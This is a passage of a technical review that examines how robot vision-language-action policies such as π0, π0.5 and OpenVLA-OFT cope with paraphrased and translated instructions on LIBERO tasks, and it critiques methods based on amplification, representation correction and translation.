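On five kinds of reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, amplification alone raised average success from 45.1% to 49.3% for π0 and from 75.6% to 76.4% for π0.5. Training π0 on paraphrases instead raised its success to 66.8%, and combining the two methods gave 65.5%.

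Even the small gain may not come from amplification. If the instruction is empty, the two predictions are identical and the formula changes nothing. Yet Zhan and colleagues report that π0's success with an empty instruction rose from 25.2% to 63.4% across the four LIBERO suites. Different fine-tuning would explain this, and the paper shows a separate training curve for the amplified version. A fair test would apply the formula to the original policy without further training.

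### Correcting the internal representation

For other languages, Dong and colleagues correct the policy's internal representation instead of the text. They first run the policy on English training demonstrations and save the representations from a middle layer. When the robot receives a translated instruction, the method finds the five saved representations most similar to the current one and averages them, giving more weight to closer matches. It then moves the current representation towards this average:

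$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha\, I_t\,(\bar h_t - h_t)$$

Here *h* is the representation at step *t*, *h* with a bar is the English average, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. *I* is 1 if enough of the five matches come from steps where the gradient ratio marks the instruction as important, and 0 otherwise.

In the nine languages, π0.5's average success over the four suites rose from between 55% and 61% to between 80% and 82%. This table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the languages:

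| Steps corrected | π0.5, Goal | π0.5, all suites | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | OpenVLA-OFT, all suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 57.5 | 11.0 | 57.7 |
| Random | 24.8 | 65.4 | 10.3 | 63.4 |
| Selected | 57.4 | 81.1 | 12.7 | 67.8 |
| All | 57.2 | 80.5 | 11.9 | 67.1 |

π0.5's improvement on Goal shows that its representations of translated instructions contain some information about the task. Without it, the method couldn't find suitable English examples, unless the saved examples came only from the requested task and so gave away the answer. The paper doesn't mention such a restriction, and OpenVLA-OFT's failure on Goal is evidence against it.

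OpenVLA-OFT improved only on the other suites, where the scene often reveals the task. For this policy, *α* is 1, so the correction entirely replaces the current representation with the English average. If the five closest matches belong to the wrong task, the robot will probably perform that wrong task smoothly. The correction may only have prevented unfamiliar text from disturbing the robot's movements.

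Correcting every step works almost as well as correcting selected steps, with a difference of less than one point for either policy. This weakens the researchers' claim that choosing the right steps is essential. They cite a slight drop in π0.5's success when one average shift between languages was applied to every step. But correcting every step with the five closest English examples works well, so the average shift probably lowered success because it ignores the current situation.

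The correction adds only 1.3% to the time a task takes, but it needs English demonstrations and access to the policy's internal values. Dong and colleagues tested it only on tasks the policy had already learned.

### Translating into English first

Translating the user's instruction before the policy receives it would need neither. Dong and colleagues found 98% to 99% agreement between the policy's predictions for back-translated and original instructions, which is indirect evidence that this could work. If success rates agree as closely, translation would recover nearly all the performance the policies lost, including on Goal, where the step-wise correction still leaves π0.5 about 40 points below its English result.

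The researchers don't report success rates for the back-translated instructions, and small differences in predicted movements can build up over an attempt. An average can also hide a problem in one suite. If the four suites contributed equally and all the disagreements were on Goal, agreement on that suite would be only 92% to 96%. Dong and colleagues compared their correction with a prompt to think in English, which hardly helped, but they didn't compare it with translation.

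The German experiment by Scherer and colleagues comes closest to directly measuring the effect of run-time translation. Translating the instructions back into English recovered 83% of the performance OpenVLA had lost, without any change to the policy. This figure is an average over four suites and covers only one language, so it doesn't show how well translation works when only the instruction identifies the task.

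Both studies also make translation look easier than it would be in practice, because their foreign sentences were translated from canonical English, and translating them back often restores the familiar words. A German speaker might instead ask the robot to switch on the "Herdplatte", which a translator could reasonably render as "hot plate", but π0.5 almost always failed with that name.

Translation therefore turns a foreign instruction into an English paraphrase, with the problems that paraphrases cause. Rewriting the translation by rule could fix some of these problems. Watts and Cui's rules for π0.5 already change "hot plate" to "stove", but they tested the rules only on English phrases. Researchers could test the combination by showing speakers of other languages videos of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, asking them to write instructions in their own languages, and comparing success after translation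 alone with success after translation and rewriting.
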